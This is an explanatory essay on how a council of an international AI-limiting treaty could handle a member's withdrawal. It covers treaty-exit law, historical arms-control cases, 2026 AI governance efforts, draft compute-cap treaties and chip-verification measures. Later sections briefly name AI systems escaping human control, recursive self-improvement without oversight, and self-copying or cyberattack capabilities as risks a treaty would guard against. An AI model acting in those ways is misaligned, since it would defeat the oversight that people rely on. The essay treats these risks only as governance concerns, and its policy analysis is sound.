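# How an international AI governance body could respond when a state leaves the treaty

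## How states leave treaties, and what AI agreements exist

Treaty withdrawal is the formal act by which a state ends its membership of an international agreement. Most treaties permit it, and a treaty among many states normally stays in force for the others after one leaves. Researchers have drafted several treaties that would restrict the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), usually by capping compute, the computing power used to train a system. Withdrawal would be a harder problem for such a treaty than for most, because only a few states can build the most capable systems. If one of them left, the treaty could remain in force but no longer achieve its purpose.

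Suppose the NATO states and China have agreed to cap the compute used in any single training run, roughly as Finke (2026) assumes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. Some years later, one of the two leading AI powers gives six months' notice that it will leave, citing extraordinary events that threaten its vital interests. The cap still binds it until the six months are over, but it can order chips and build data centres before then. The other leading power has to decide whether to keep holding its own companies back while a rival prepares to overtake them. The treaty's council, a small group of states that takes decisions between full meetings, must determine whether the notice is valid, whether the cap still protects anybody without this member, whether a concession would keep it in, and, if not, what it owes the others after it leaves. Finke's paper is one of the few about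 how an AI agreement might end, and even Finke puts the handling of a disputed withdrawal beyond the paper's scope.

### The organs of a treaty

A treaty that needs regular management usually has some or all of four organs. The conference of the parties brings every member together, often once a year, and makes the final decisions on how the treaty develops. The council is smaller and can meet at short notice. The council of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, is a Board of Governors of 35 states. The secretariat is the permanent staff, including any inspectors. The depositary keeps the official text and receives signatures, ratifications (the acts by which states formally accept the treaty) and notices of withdrawal. The UN Secretary-General is the depositary for many treaties.

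States withdraw from treaties almost entirely through the depositary. In *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, the legal scholar Laurence Helfer (2019) calls the mechanics simple. A senior official, usually the foreign minister, sends the depositary a brief statement that the state will cease to be a party on a certain date. Most of these statements give no reasons. Unless the state retracts its notice, the withdrawal takes effect on that date and ends the state's future obligations and its seat in any institution the treaty created.

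No step in this sequence requires a council's decision. According to Helfer, the international rules exist to make it clear and objective whether a state is a party on a given day. A state's status would be less clear and objective if every exit had to wait for other governments' approval. A council that assesses departures would therefore be an addition to ordinary treaty practice, and the treaty's text would have to give it that task.

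### Exit clauses and notice periods

An exit clause is the article of a treaty that sets out when and how a member may leave. *Terminating Treaties*, an earlier handbook chapter by Helfer, shows that these clauses vary a good deal. Some let a state leave at any time. Others bar exit for the first few years, allow it only at fixed intervals or tie it to a particular event, and a few end membership automatically when a state joins a successor treaty. In a random sample of 142 agreements that Koremenos and Nau studied in 2010, 60 per cent had an exit clause. Human rights agreements almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most of the agreements were bilateral, so the sample is a weak guide to treaties with many parties.

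States do use these clauses. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals across 5,416 multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004. The withdrawals came from only 191 of the agreements, an average of about eight each. States often leave an old convention together because they are all moving to its replacement, so some of this clustering is harmless and does not show one exit setting off the next.

The notice period is the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the withdrawal taking effect, most often six or twelve months. All parties, including the one leaving, remain bound by every obligation during this period, and the leaving state remains responsible afterwards for any breach it committed before the period ended. Helfer sees this as a deterrent to states that want to quit and immediately violate the rules. The notice period also gives states time to reconsider. North Korea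 gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, but reversed the decision before the period ended. South Africa revoked its 2016 notice to leave the International Criminal Court after its High Court held the notice unconstitutional.

Arms control treaties often include a supreme-interests clause, which lets a state leave only for a grave reason. The best-known is Article X of the NPT, under which a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to all other parties and the UN Security Council, and must state what the events are.

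The condition is weaker than it sounds because the state that wants to leave decides whether it has been met. Helfer notes that treaties of this kind generally work this way, and adds elsewhere that departing states easily satisfy any duty to explain themselves. In 2002 the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union to limit missile defences, under a clause with nearly the same wording. President George W. Bush publicly justified leaving by saying that the treaty hindered protection against future attacks by terrorists or rogue states. Other governments would struggle to disprove a future threat of that sort. An AI power could justify leaving in a very similar way by citing a competitor's secret data centre.

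Notice periods in arms control and environmental treaties run from three months to two years. The terms below, except the NPT's, come from Finke's survey of comparable agreements.

| Treaty | Notice | Condition for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years | None, but only after about 14 years |
| NPT (1968) | 3 months | Supreme interests |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | 3 months | Extraordinary events |
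| START, US-Soviet nuclear arms (1991) | 6 months | Supreme interests |
| New START, US-Russian nuclear arms (2010) | 3 months | Supreme interests |
| Paris Agreement on climate (2015) | 1 year | None, but only after 3 years in force |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | 12 months | Supreme interests; no exit during an armed conflict |

Several weapons treaties have the shortest notice periods for withdrawal, even though a sudden exit from them might do the most damage. An AI treaty that copied the NPT's notice period would give its council three months to assess the departure, argue against it and negotiate.

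### Why states want a way out

Governments negotiating a treaty are unsure what the other parties want, how those parties will behave and what shocks may come. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy against a treaty that goes wrong. Such a clause makes more states willing to join and to accept deeper commitments. It also lets a state that finds the treaty unbearable leave openly instead of staying in and cheating.

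The same clause weakens the promise, because a state can leave, or credibly threaten to, whenever compliance becomes burdensome. Its partners know this, so those that would prefer to cooperate have less reason to commit money and political capital to a treaty that may not last. Negotiators therefore have to set exit conditions strict enough to discourage opportunists but not so strict that they deter states that might have joined. Helfer supports this account with the variety of exit clauses, which suggests that governments think about them, but does not measure how many more states join because a clause exists. The account should therefore be treated only as a plausible theory of treaty design.

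Some states use withdrawal to bargain. The United States left the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in the 1970s and 1980s, cut off its funding to put pressure on their members, and later rejoined both. The Soviet Union and its allies had done much the same in the 1950s. A council that receives a notice of withdrawal will therefore not know at first whether the state's decision is final or a way to start negotiations.

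Helfer's insurance argument also applies to AI, where there is more uncertainty to insure against. Finke expects governments' views of AI's risks and benefits to change faster than their views in other fields, so they will want a plausible way out. A treaty that leaves them too little sovereignty makes violation more likely. But Finke's support for a withdrawal clause assumes that some state outside the treaty has a realistic chance of building frontier AI, meaning systems at the leading edge of capability. If there were no such state, Finke would recommend having no withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty and the controversial uses of the clauses in the ABM Treaty and the NPT.

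The naval treaty is weak evidence for making exit difficult. By Finke's own account, several parties broke it in spirit or outright, and Japan eventually gave notice that it would withdraw. Helfer's point that states hold back when they think their partners may leave is a better argument. A state that keeps its data centres below the cap gives something up every month, and it will keep doing so only while it expects its main rival to do the same.

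### AI agreements at the end of 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty in force limits the development of frontier AI, and no AI agreement has a council with the power to respond when a member leaves. The existing AI arrangements are one treaty about human rights, one new organisation and several declarations.

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a treaty of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union (EU). Non-European states can also sign it, and signing began in September 2024. When Albania signed in June 2026, the Council of Europe (2026) put the total at 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. China has not signed. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework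 Convention on Artificial Intelligence* record, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists only the EU as having ratified it.

The Council of Europe's convention would require each party to identify and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether certain uses need a moratorium or a ban. It would not set any caps, even if it entered into force. Parties would not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

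Article 35 lets a party denounce the convention at any time, without giving a reason, by writing to the Secretary General of the Council of Europe. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period. The convention has a conference of the parties and a secretariat but no council. The conference may make recommendations and help to settle disputes amicably. It has no specific power to respond when a state leaves the convention, but it may restrict the participation of a state that has lost its Council of Europe membership over a serious violation of that organisation's statute.

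China proposed the new organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will have its seat in Shanghai. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that twenty-nine states signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They include China, Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States is not a member. China describes the organisation's purpose as promoting international cooperation and global governance in AI, which does not include limiting what AI models members may train.

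Other governments have so far only called for stronger measures. On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, asked for mandatory testing of frontier models before release. They also asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. Such a body could plausibly add a council. But the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India were among the powers that did not sign the call, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

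Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web (November 2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China did not sign this agreement either.

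The US and China have been discussing AI with each other. In September 2026, Axios reported plans for a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Their presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, and the US side described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put that into a written statement, Voice of America reported (*US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, November 2026). On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, November 2026). If states take up that call, they will have to decide whether to include an exit clause.

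### Draft treaties that would limit AI development

The evidence on treaties that restrict frontier AI therefore comes from researchers' written proposals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) is the earliest full text among the drafts that matter most for exit. Its parties would ban any AI system that takes more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer) to develop, and would regulate systems above 10²¹. They would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence outright. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. The draft only obliges members to negotiate about creating an agency to verify compliance.

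Article XIII of the draft copies the NPT's supreme-interests clause almost word for word and sets a notice period of six months. A withdrawing state must send its statement of extraordinary events to the depositary, the UN Secretary-General, but nobody is assigned to assess it, and the dispute article only requires the parties to consult. Because the conference would meet only once a year, a state could give notice shortly after one meeting and leave well before the next, unless the others called an extra session. The treaty would also enter into force with two ratifications, so it might start with so few members that a single withdrawal would end it.

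The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would allow frontier AI development to continue until it is judged too dangerous. The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, first proposed it, drawing on the idea of "if-then commitments" that take effect when an AI system shows a dangerous capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) sets out a fuller version, in which developers above a compute threshold would have to undergo audits of their models, security and internal governance. AI safety institutes, the public bodies set up by several governments to test advanced models, would set the threshold and judge the results. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that its development paused.

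Scholefield and colleagues hold that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective, yet their list of provisions has no exit clause. The general law of treaties presumes against withdrawal when a treaty has no such clause, but the parties would be left to argue about the rule just when a member wanted to leave. A government whose leading company has just been ordered to pause has an obvious motive to leave, and the proposal includes no notice period to delay its exit and no council to respond.

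Finke's paper, from a workshop at a machine learning conference in July 2026, makes a recommendation but does not include treaty text. The limits it recommends would last five years. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limits by two years or let them end. A single state could leave earlier because of extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice.

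The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers argue that superintelligence built with present methods would lead to human extinction, produced the draft with the most elaborate institutions, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026). The draft limits training compute, as the others do, and adds a council. Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would be technically sufficient to prevent superintelligence if states adopted it today, but concede that the political will does not yet exist. A separate draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has a supreme-interests clause with twelve months' notice, twice as long as Miotti's.

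## Withdrawal, breach and the spirit of a treaty

A state that no longer wants to keep to a treaty can withdraw under the treaty's rules, break them openly, suspend its participation, or remain a member and cheat. The other parties have different rights in each case, so a council has to establish what the state has done before it can respond. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) supplies default rules for agreements that lack their own. The United States signed the Convention but never ratified it. But American governments accept many of its rules as customary law, which binds states because they consistently treat it as binding. Helfer notes that lawyers have not settled whether the rules on exit are customary law.

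### Four ways to stop complying

| Act | What the state does | Is it still a party? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful withdrawal | Announces that it will leave and follows the rules for leaving | Yes, until the notice period ends |
| Open breach | Breaks its obligations without hiding it | Yes |
| Suspension | Announces that it will stop performing some or all of its obligations for a time | Yes |
| Hidden violation | Breaks its obligations while claiming to meet them | Yes |

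Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. It normally has to leave the whole treaty, so an AI power could not drop the inspections and keep its seat on the council. Once the exit takes effect, Article 70 frees the state from further obligations under the treaty but preserves the rights and duties that arose while it was a member. Its exit gives the other parties no right to retaliate, but they can try to change its mind before the exit takes effect, because until then it may revoke its notice.

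Where a treaty has no exit clause, Article 56 bars withdrawal unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state with such a right must give at least twelve months' notice. The published provisions of the Conditional AI Safety Treaty include no exit clause, so Article 56 would apply, but it is unclear whether a state could leave under it. Helfer traces the article to a disagreement among the Convention's drafters. One of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed that states could leave trade treaties, alliances and treaties that found international organisations, but not peace or disarmament treaties. The drafters were divided over this and compromised on the vaguer test of each treaty's "nature". An AI treaty that limits compute and founds an organisation to check the limit would have fitted both the group Waldock thought states could leave and the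 group he thought they could not.

The remaining states may want to leave too. Article 62 lets a party withdraw from a treaty or suspend it after a fundamental change of circumstances. The parties must not have foreseen the change, their consent must have depended on the old circumstances, and the change must radically transform their remaining obligations. Finke thinks a likely trigger in an AI agreement would be a non-signatory that gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. The exit of a leading member would create such a non-signatory. But an exit clause is evidence that the parties foresaw departures, and the cap on the remaining parties would not change. It would be much easier for a remaining party to use the exit clause.

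The other parties have stronger rights after an open breach, provided that it is "material". Article 60 defines a material breach as a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. In a treaty between two states, the injured party may then terminate or suspend the treaty. In a treaty with more parties:

- All the others, acting unanimously, may suspend or end the treaty, either with the violator alone or among everyone.
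- A party that the breach specially affects may suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party except the violator may suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position.

The drafters wrote the last of these rules with disarmament treaties in mind, and a compute cap is similar to a disarmament treaty. If a leading AI power openly trained a model far above the cap, every other member could probably stop complying without waiting for a collective decision. Unanimous action would be harder to organise, but it could amount to expelling the violator and keeping the treaty for the rest. Article 60 also lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so negotiators could require the council to find a breach before any party suspends the treaty.

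Suspension is lawful if the treaty provides for it, if all parties consent, or on certain other grounds, such as a material breach by another party or a fundamental change of circumstances. Otherwise, the suspending state is in breach. A state that suspends lawfully remains a party, and Article 72 requires it to avoid acts that would obstruct the treaty's resumption. This duty could matter a good deal for AI. A state can put a missile back into storage, but if it trains a model above the cap during a suspension, it keeps the model and whatever its researchers learned.

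A hidden violation gives the other parties the same rights as an open one, but only once they find it. Until then, the violator keeps its vote, its access to inspection reports and the benefit of everyone else's restraint. The others can also lose their rights by waiting, because under Article 45 a state that knows the facts and acquiesces in the treaty's continued operation may no longer invoke the breach. If council members suspect a secret training run, they should put on record that they reserve their rights while inspectors investigate.

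The Convention has a procedure for disputes over these claims, but it is slow. A state that invokes a breach or changed circumstances must notify the others, give its reasons and, except in special urgency, wait at least three months. If another party objects and they do not settle the matter within twelve months, any party to the dispute can ask the UN Secretary-General to start conciliation. A five-member commission then has a year to produce a non-binding report. The process can take more than two years, whereas the AI proposals that specify a notice period set it at four to twelve months.

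### Two hard cases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating it with a missile later identified as the 9M729. Russia denied that the missile's range was long enough to violate the treaty, and accused the United States of violations. NATO's foreign ministers backed the American charge in December 2018. In early February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations, citing a material breach, and also gave six months' notice of withdrawal under the treaty's supreme-interests clause. Russia suspended its obligations in response. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

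The American suspension was lawful only if Russia had committed a material breach. The withdrawal required only that the United States decide that extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests, so it might have been valid even if the accusation against Russia was mistaken. American officials had also complained that China, which was not a party, could build the banned missiles freely, so the alleged breach may not have been the only motive.

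The treaty had a joint commission where the two sides could discuss compliance, but no body that could rule on it. When a state leaves over an alleged violation, an AI council should make separate findings on the violation and the exit. Otherwise a state could use an unproven accusation to excuse its departure, or a real violator could escape attention while others argued about the state that left.

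New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. In February 2023 President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending participation. Finke records that Russia alleged American non-compliance. Russia also objected to American support for Ukraine. It promised to stay within the treaty's limits on warheads and launchers, but it refused inspections and stopped sharing the required data. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and later withheld its own data, but did not withdraw. The treaty expired in February 2026.

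Since neither the treaty nor the United States permitted a suspension, Russia needed one of the Convention's other grounds. A claim of changed circumstances would have been weak because, although relations had collapsed, Russia's obligations to count warheads and host inspections were much the same as before. American non-compliance could have justified a suspension only if it amounted to a material breach, and no neutral body examined the charge. Russia also did not give three months' notice.

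The suspension was therefore most likely an open breach, despite being called a suspension. It was a material breach if the inspections were essential to the treaty's purpose, and they probably were, because neither side could trust the limits for long without them. An AI power might well try the same thing, promising to respect the compute cap while shutting inspectors out of its data centres.

### Who judges the reasons for leaving

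Lawyers disagree about who may judge whether the "extraordinary events" required by a supreme-interests clause have occurred. Joyner argues in *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* that the withdrawing state alone decides. The NPT gives each party the right to leave "if it decides" that such events have occurred, and the party's notice must describe the events that "it regards as" a threat to its supreme interests. Joyner finds nothing in the negotiating history that contradicts this reading.

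Joyner also cites the American exit from the ABM Treaty. President Bush named no specific event clearly related to the treaty's subject, yet no state, including Russia, disputed the validity of the American reasons. Joyner concludes that other governments and the UN Security Council may question or criticise a state's reasons but may not overrule them. The only limit is good faith, which means that the state's reasons must not be a pretext. Joyner also thinks that errors in the notice do not invalidate an exit, and so accepts that North Korea left the NPT in 2003, which many governments dispute.

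The stricter view relies on other words in the same clause. The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", so a trade quarrel, for example, would not qualify. On this reading, the other parties may check whether the events happened, whether they concern the treaty's subject and whether the state has given its real reasons. Helfer's account of treaty law gives this reading some support. In that account, a state that ratifies a treaty accepts its conditions for leaving, and an exit that does not meet them is ineffective. McLachlan (2019), in *The assault on international adjudication and the limits of withdrawal*, argues that because a withdrawal affects the other parties, they have a collective interest in constraining it, particularly where the treaty provides a forum. McLachlan is writing about international courts, so the argument applies to an AI council only by analogy.

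There is some precedent for a treaty body ruling on an exit. In 1997 North Korea tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, concluded that no state could withdraw from it. According to Helfer, the committee reasoned that the absence of an exit clause was deliberate and that the rights belonged to the people living in each state. Under a supreme-interests clause, an AI council would have to decide whether a government's reasons for leaving were good enough, a question the committee did not have to answer.

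For a clause with the NPT's wording, Joyner has the better argument, because the phrase "if it decides" comes before the whole condition, including the requirement that events relate to the treaty's subject. The ABM example is weaker support, since that treaty had only two parties and Russia may have had political reasons for not contesting the exit. But under both views the withdrawing state must act in good faith, so a council could examine whether it had, even if it could not refuse the exit.

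If the leaving state alone decides whether its reasons justify withdrawal, the council can confirm that an authorised official gave the notice, establish when it takes effect, ask questions and publish its opinion of the answers. It can also look for signs of a pretext. For example, a state might blame a rival's secret data centre but oppose sending inspectors to look for it, or it might have ordered the chips for its own giant training run a year before it claims to have learned of the site. Either would cast doubt on the state's sincerity, but the withdrawal would probably still be valid.

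If the stricter view is right, the same facts could make the withdrawal legally ineffective. The treaty would still bind the state, and the state's next training run above the cap would be a breach. Miotti's draft repeats the NPT's wording, so its parties would probably have only the weaker power to question and criticise. To give a council more power, negotiators would have to replace "if it decides" with a test that the council applies, and some states might then refuse to join.

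### What the spirit of a treaty is

A state can leave lawfully, for sincere reasons, and still defeat what the treaty was for. People often call this the spirit of the treaty. The Vienna Convention has no article on a treaty's spirit, but several of its rules protect something very close to it:

- Article 26 requires parties to perform a treaty in good faith.
- Article 31 requires them to interpret it in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in the light of the treaty's "object and purpose". The context includes the preamble and annexes, and the parties' later agreements and practice also count.
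- Article 18 protects the purpose before the treaty is even in force. A state that has signed must not defeat the object and purpose while it decides whether to ratify.
- Article 60(3)(b) uses the purpose to separate material breaches from lesser ones.

The Convention does not define "object and purpose" or assign anyone to identify it for a given treaty. The spirit of a treaty can be defined as the result its parties jointly set out to achieve, as shown in the treaty's text, preamble and annexes and in their later agreements. One government's private hopes do not count. Interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, so the purpose can help settle what an unclear rule means but cannot add an obligation that the parties never accepted. A council could therefore find that the purpose is failing without finding that anyone broke the treaty.

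This can easily happen under a compute cap. Finke points out that AI development continues under such a cap, because better training data and algorithms let developers achieve more with the same compute. Suppose that every year these improvements halve the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. After *n* years, a training run at the cap would match one that used 2ⁿ times as much compute when the treaty began. Under Miotti's cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a legal run after four years would match one of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start.

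Every party would have obeyed the cap, so none could invoke Article 60, even though AI might have passed the level of danger that the cap was meant to prevent. The parties could amend the treaty to lower the cap, but unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it. The state with the best algorithms might have the most to lose from a lower cap, and it could reject the amendment.

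Conversely, a state might withdraw because it objects to the inspectors or the budget, yet keep all its training runs below the cap. It would no longer owe the other states anything under the treaty, but its AI development would be no more dangerous than before. The others would lose their assurance that it was staying below the cap, since it could exceed the cap without notice and they would have no inspectors there to see it. A council would do better to ask this state to readmit the inspectors than to argue about its membership.

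### Perplexity as a yardstick

In late 2026 two leading AI companies discussed whether developers could use a better measure than compute. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's scores for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He proposed "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross each limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone.

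OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say what the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

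A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss *L* is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that always gave the next token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

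A perplexity limit would close part of the gap that better algorithms create in a compute cap. A developer with better algorithms would reach the limit using less compute, but would still have to stop there. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter, Tenobrus, who considers perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute alone for this reason. Tenobrus argues that much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

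Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but described drawbacks to basing a limit on it. Developers measure loss after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model skills such as solving science problems and writing code.

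Reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, can make a large difference to a model's capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had nearly equal losses after pretraining, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of capability and GPT-4o scored 127, and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the difference. A loss limit that allowed GPT-4o would therefore have allowed o3 as well. Such a limit would also encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Summarising Anthropic's objections, Lorica notes that companies could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, and so be ready to move quickly once the limit rose.

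Developers could also manipulate the score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be good, though less good than other ways of slowing development, and that it could be part of a wider set of limits.

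The two companies also described the purpose of a limit differently. Altman and Brockman wanted to preserve people's control over the future by limiting how far AI exceeds them. Kaplan said he was concerned about recursive self-improvement without human oversight, in which AI systems build their own successors. These aims overlap, but a company could be far from the first danger and still face the second. The discussion was about voluntary limits among companies, but governments that wrote a single number into a treaty would have the same problem, and might find out only in a crisis that they had wanted it for different reasons.

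### What the treaty text must settle

A council needs the parties to state their aims in advance, in order of priority. Finke notes that they would have to agree on why they are limiting AI as well as on the limit. They might be worried about AI systems escaping human control, military uses that upset deterrence, engineered pandemics and mass unemployment. The ranking matters if, for example, a departing state offers to keep strict controls against engineered pandemics but not the compute cap. That may be a good bargain if the treaty puts misuse first, but a poor one if it puts loss of control first.

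The parties could put the ranking of the treaty's aims in the preamble, and under Article 31 it would still guide interpretation. They may resist, because vague aims are easier to agree on. If they do, the council would have to rank the aims itself during a notice period, with the leaving state disputing every choice.

The treaty should also name indicators that show whether it is achieving its aims. Finke identifies a trade-off between accuracy and ease of verification. Training compute is relatively easy to verify but becomes a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve. Tests of what a system can do, such as copying itself or carrying out cyberattacks without help, measure the danger more directly, but nobody has yet defined these abilities in a way that withstands deliberate gaming. Another possible indicator is the number of AI accidents and attacks, but Finke considers a low number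 only weak evidence of safety and warns that someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could cause incidents on purpose.

Since each indicator can mislead, the council should use several, including at least one measure of whether people can still monitor what the systems do. The treaty should also specify who may revise the indicators. If every revision needs a formal amendment, a party that benefits from an outdated indicator can refuse to accept the new one.

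Finally, the treaty needs a list of core duties, the provisions that the parties agree are essential to its purpose. For a compute treaty, these would probably include the cap, inspections, the declaration of large data centres and a ban on moving oversized training runs to non-members. Without a list, a dispute over a material breach begins with an argument about whether the provision was essential. If New START had named inspections as a core duty, Russia could not have refused them and still claimed to be keeping the essential part of the treaty. When a state withdraws, the council could also use the list to ask which core duties the state will continue to perform as a non-member.

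## Measuring what a departure does to an AI treaty

Once a council knows that a state is leaving and what the treaty was for, it has to estimate how much of that purpose will survive. An effect assessment is a formal finding on this question. It is separate from a finding of breach, since even a serious violation by a minor party may do little harm. A precedent is the Open Skies Treaty on unarmed surveillance flights, whose members must meet after a notice of withdrawal to consider the withdrawal's effect. None of the draft AI treaties lists what a council should measure.

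The finding that matters most is whether the leaving state is a pivotal party, one without which the treaty can no longer achieve its purpose. A state can be pivotal because it has a large share of the world's AI chips, because it controls a factory that everybody else depends on, or because another large power stays only while it does. The council would have to look at five effects:

| Effect of the departure | What the council has to estimate | Power it needs |
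|---|---|---|
| Capability no longer covered | The chips, models and researchers that leave with the state | A register of chips and data centres, kept up to date before anyone gives notice |
| Breakout time | How soon the state could do what the treaty forbids | Inspections during the notice period |
| Lost inspection access and supply-chain control | What the other parties can no longer see or block | A duty to answer questions, and access to national intelligence |
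| Lost money and staff | Which tasks the treaty body can no longer perform | Records of each party's payments and seconded staff |
| Changed incentives | Which parties might leave next | Authority to question every party, not only the one leaving |

### Chips, models and factories

The simplest measure of lost capability is the leaving state's share of the members' compute. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give a council most of the data needed to calculate this. Within 120 days of the agreement's start, each party would have to register every cluster of AI chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The register would list the chips' location, type and number, with serial numbers where available. Parties would update it at least every 90 days and announce planned transfers 14 days ahead.

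If the register is nearly 90 days old when a state gives three months' notice, the council should be able to demand a new one immediately rather than wait for the next routine update. It also needs the old entries, because a state that plans to leave has a reason to understate what it owns, and inspectors can spot a sudden fall in its reported holdings only by comparing them with earlier figures. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters of more than 10,000 chips on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest clusters on the register would take up to two years, so a state that left in the first year would do so before anyone had a complete baseline.

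To judge how long it has to respond, the council would have to test the departing state's models as well as count its chips, because a share of compute does not show how close the state is to the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest, the next closest developer would probably need a couple of years. Finke similarly puts Chinese models about seven months behind American ones. So the council might have years to respond if a third country left, but months at most if the United States or China did.

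Some states could be pivotal even though they have hardly any AI chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, according to Scher and colleagues, and two or three companies dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need. If the Netherlands left a compute treaty, the members would lose very little compute, but they would also lose their influence over who buys ASML's machines, which might matter far more a few years later.

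The draft deals with part of this problem in advance. Members can transfer chip-making equipment to each other only with the consensus of the Executive Council, the agreement's governing body, which must weigh the risk that the recipient will divert the equipment or withdraw. The council may also limit yearly chip production so that no party can build a stockpile that would shorten its path to superintelligence after leaving. Because both provisions require judgements about possible departures, a council that made them regularly would have much of its effect assessment ready when a state gave notice.

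### What the others can no longer see

Scher and colleagues rate how useful each method of finding another country's chips is for clusters of different sizes. Satellite images and power monitoring are very useful for sites with 10,000 chips or more. At 1,000 chips, satellites are only somewhat useful, and below that neither method helps. After a state leaves, the remaining members could therefore still watch its large data centres from space, but for smaller ones they would have to rely on sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market. Inspectors should spend the notice period on the small and medium-sized sites, since those will be the hardest to check later.

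Under the draft, any party may request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The state being inspected must grant access within 24 hours, and inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year in one party's territory. However, the Executive Council must approve each inspection by consensus, so a departing state with a seat on the council could block a visit to its own sites.

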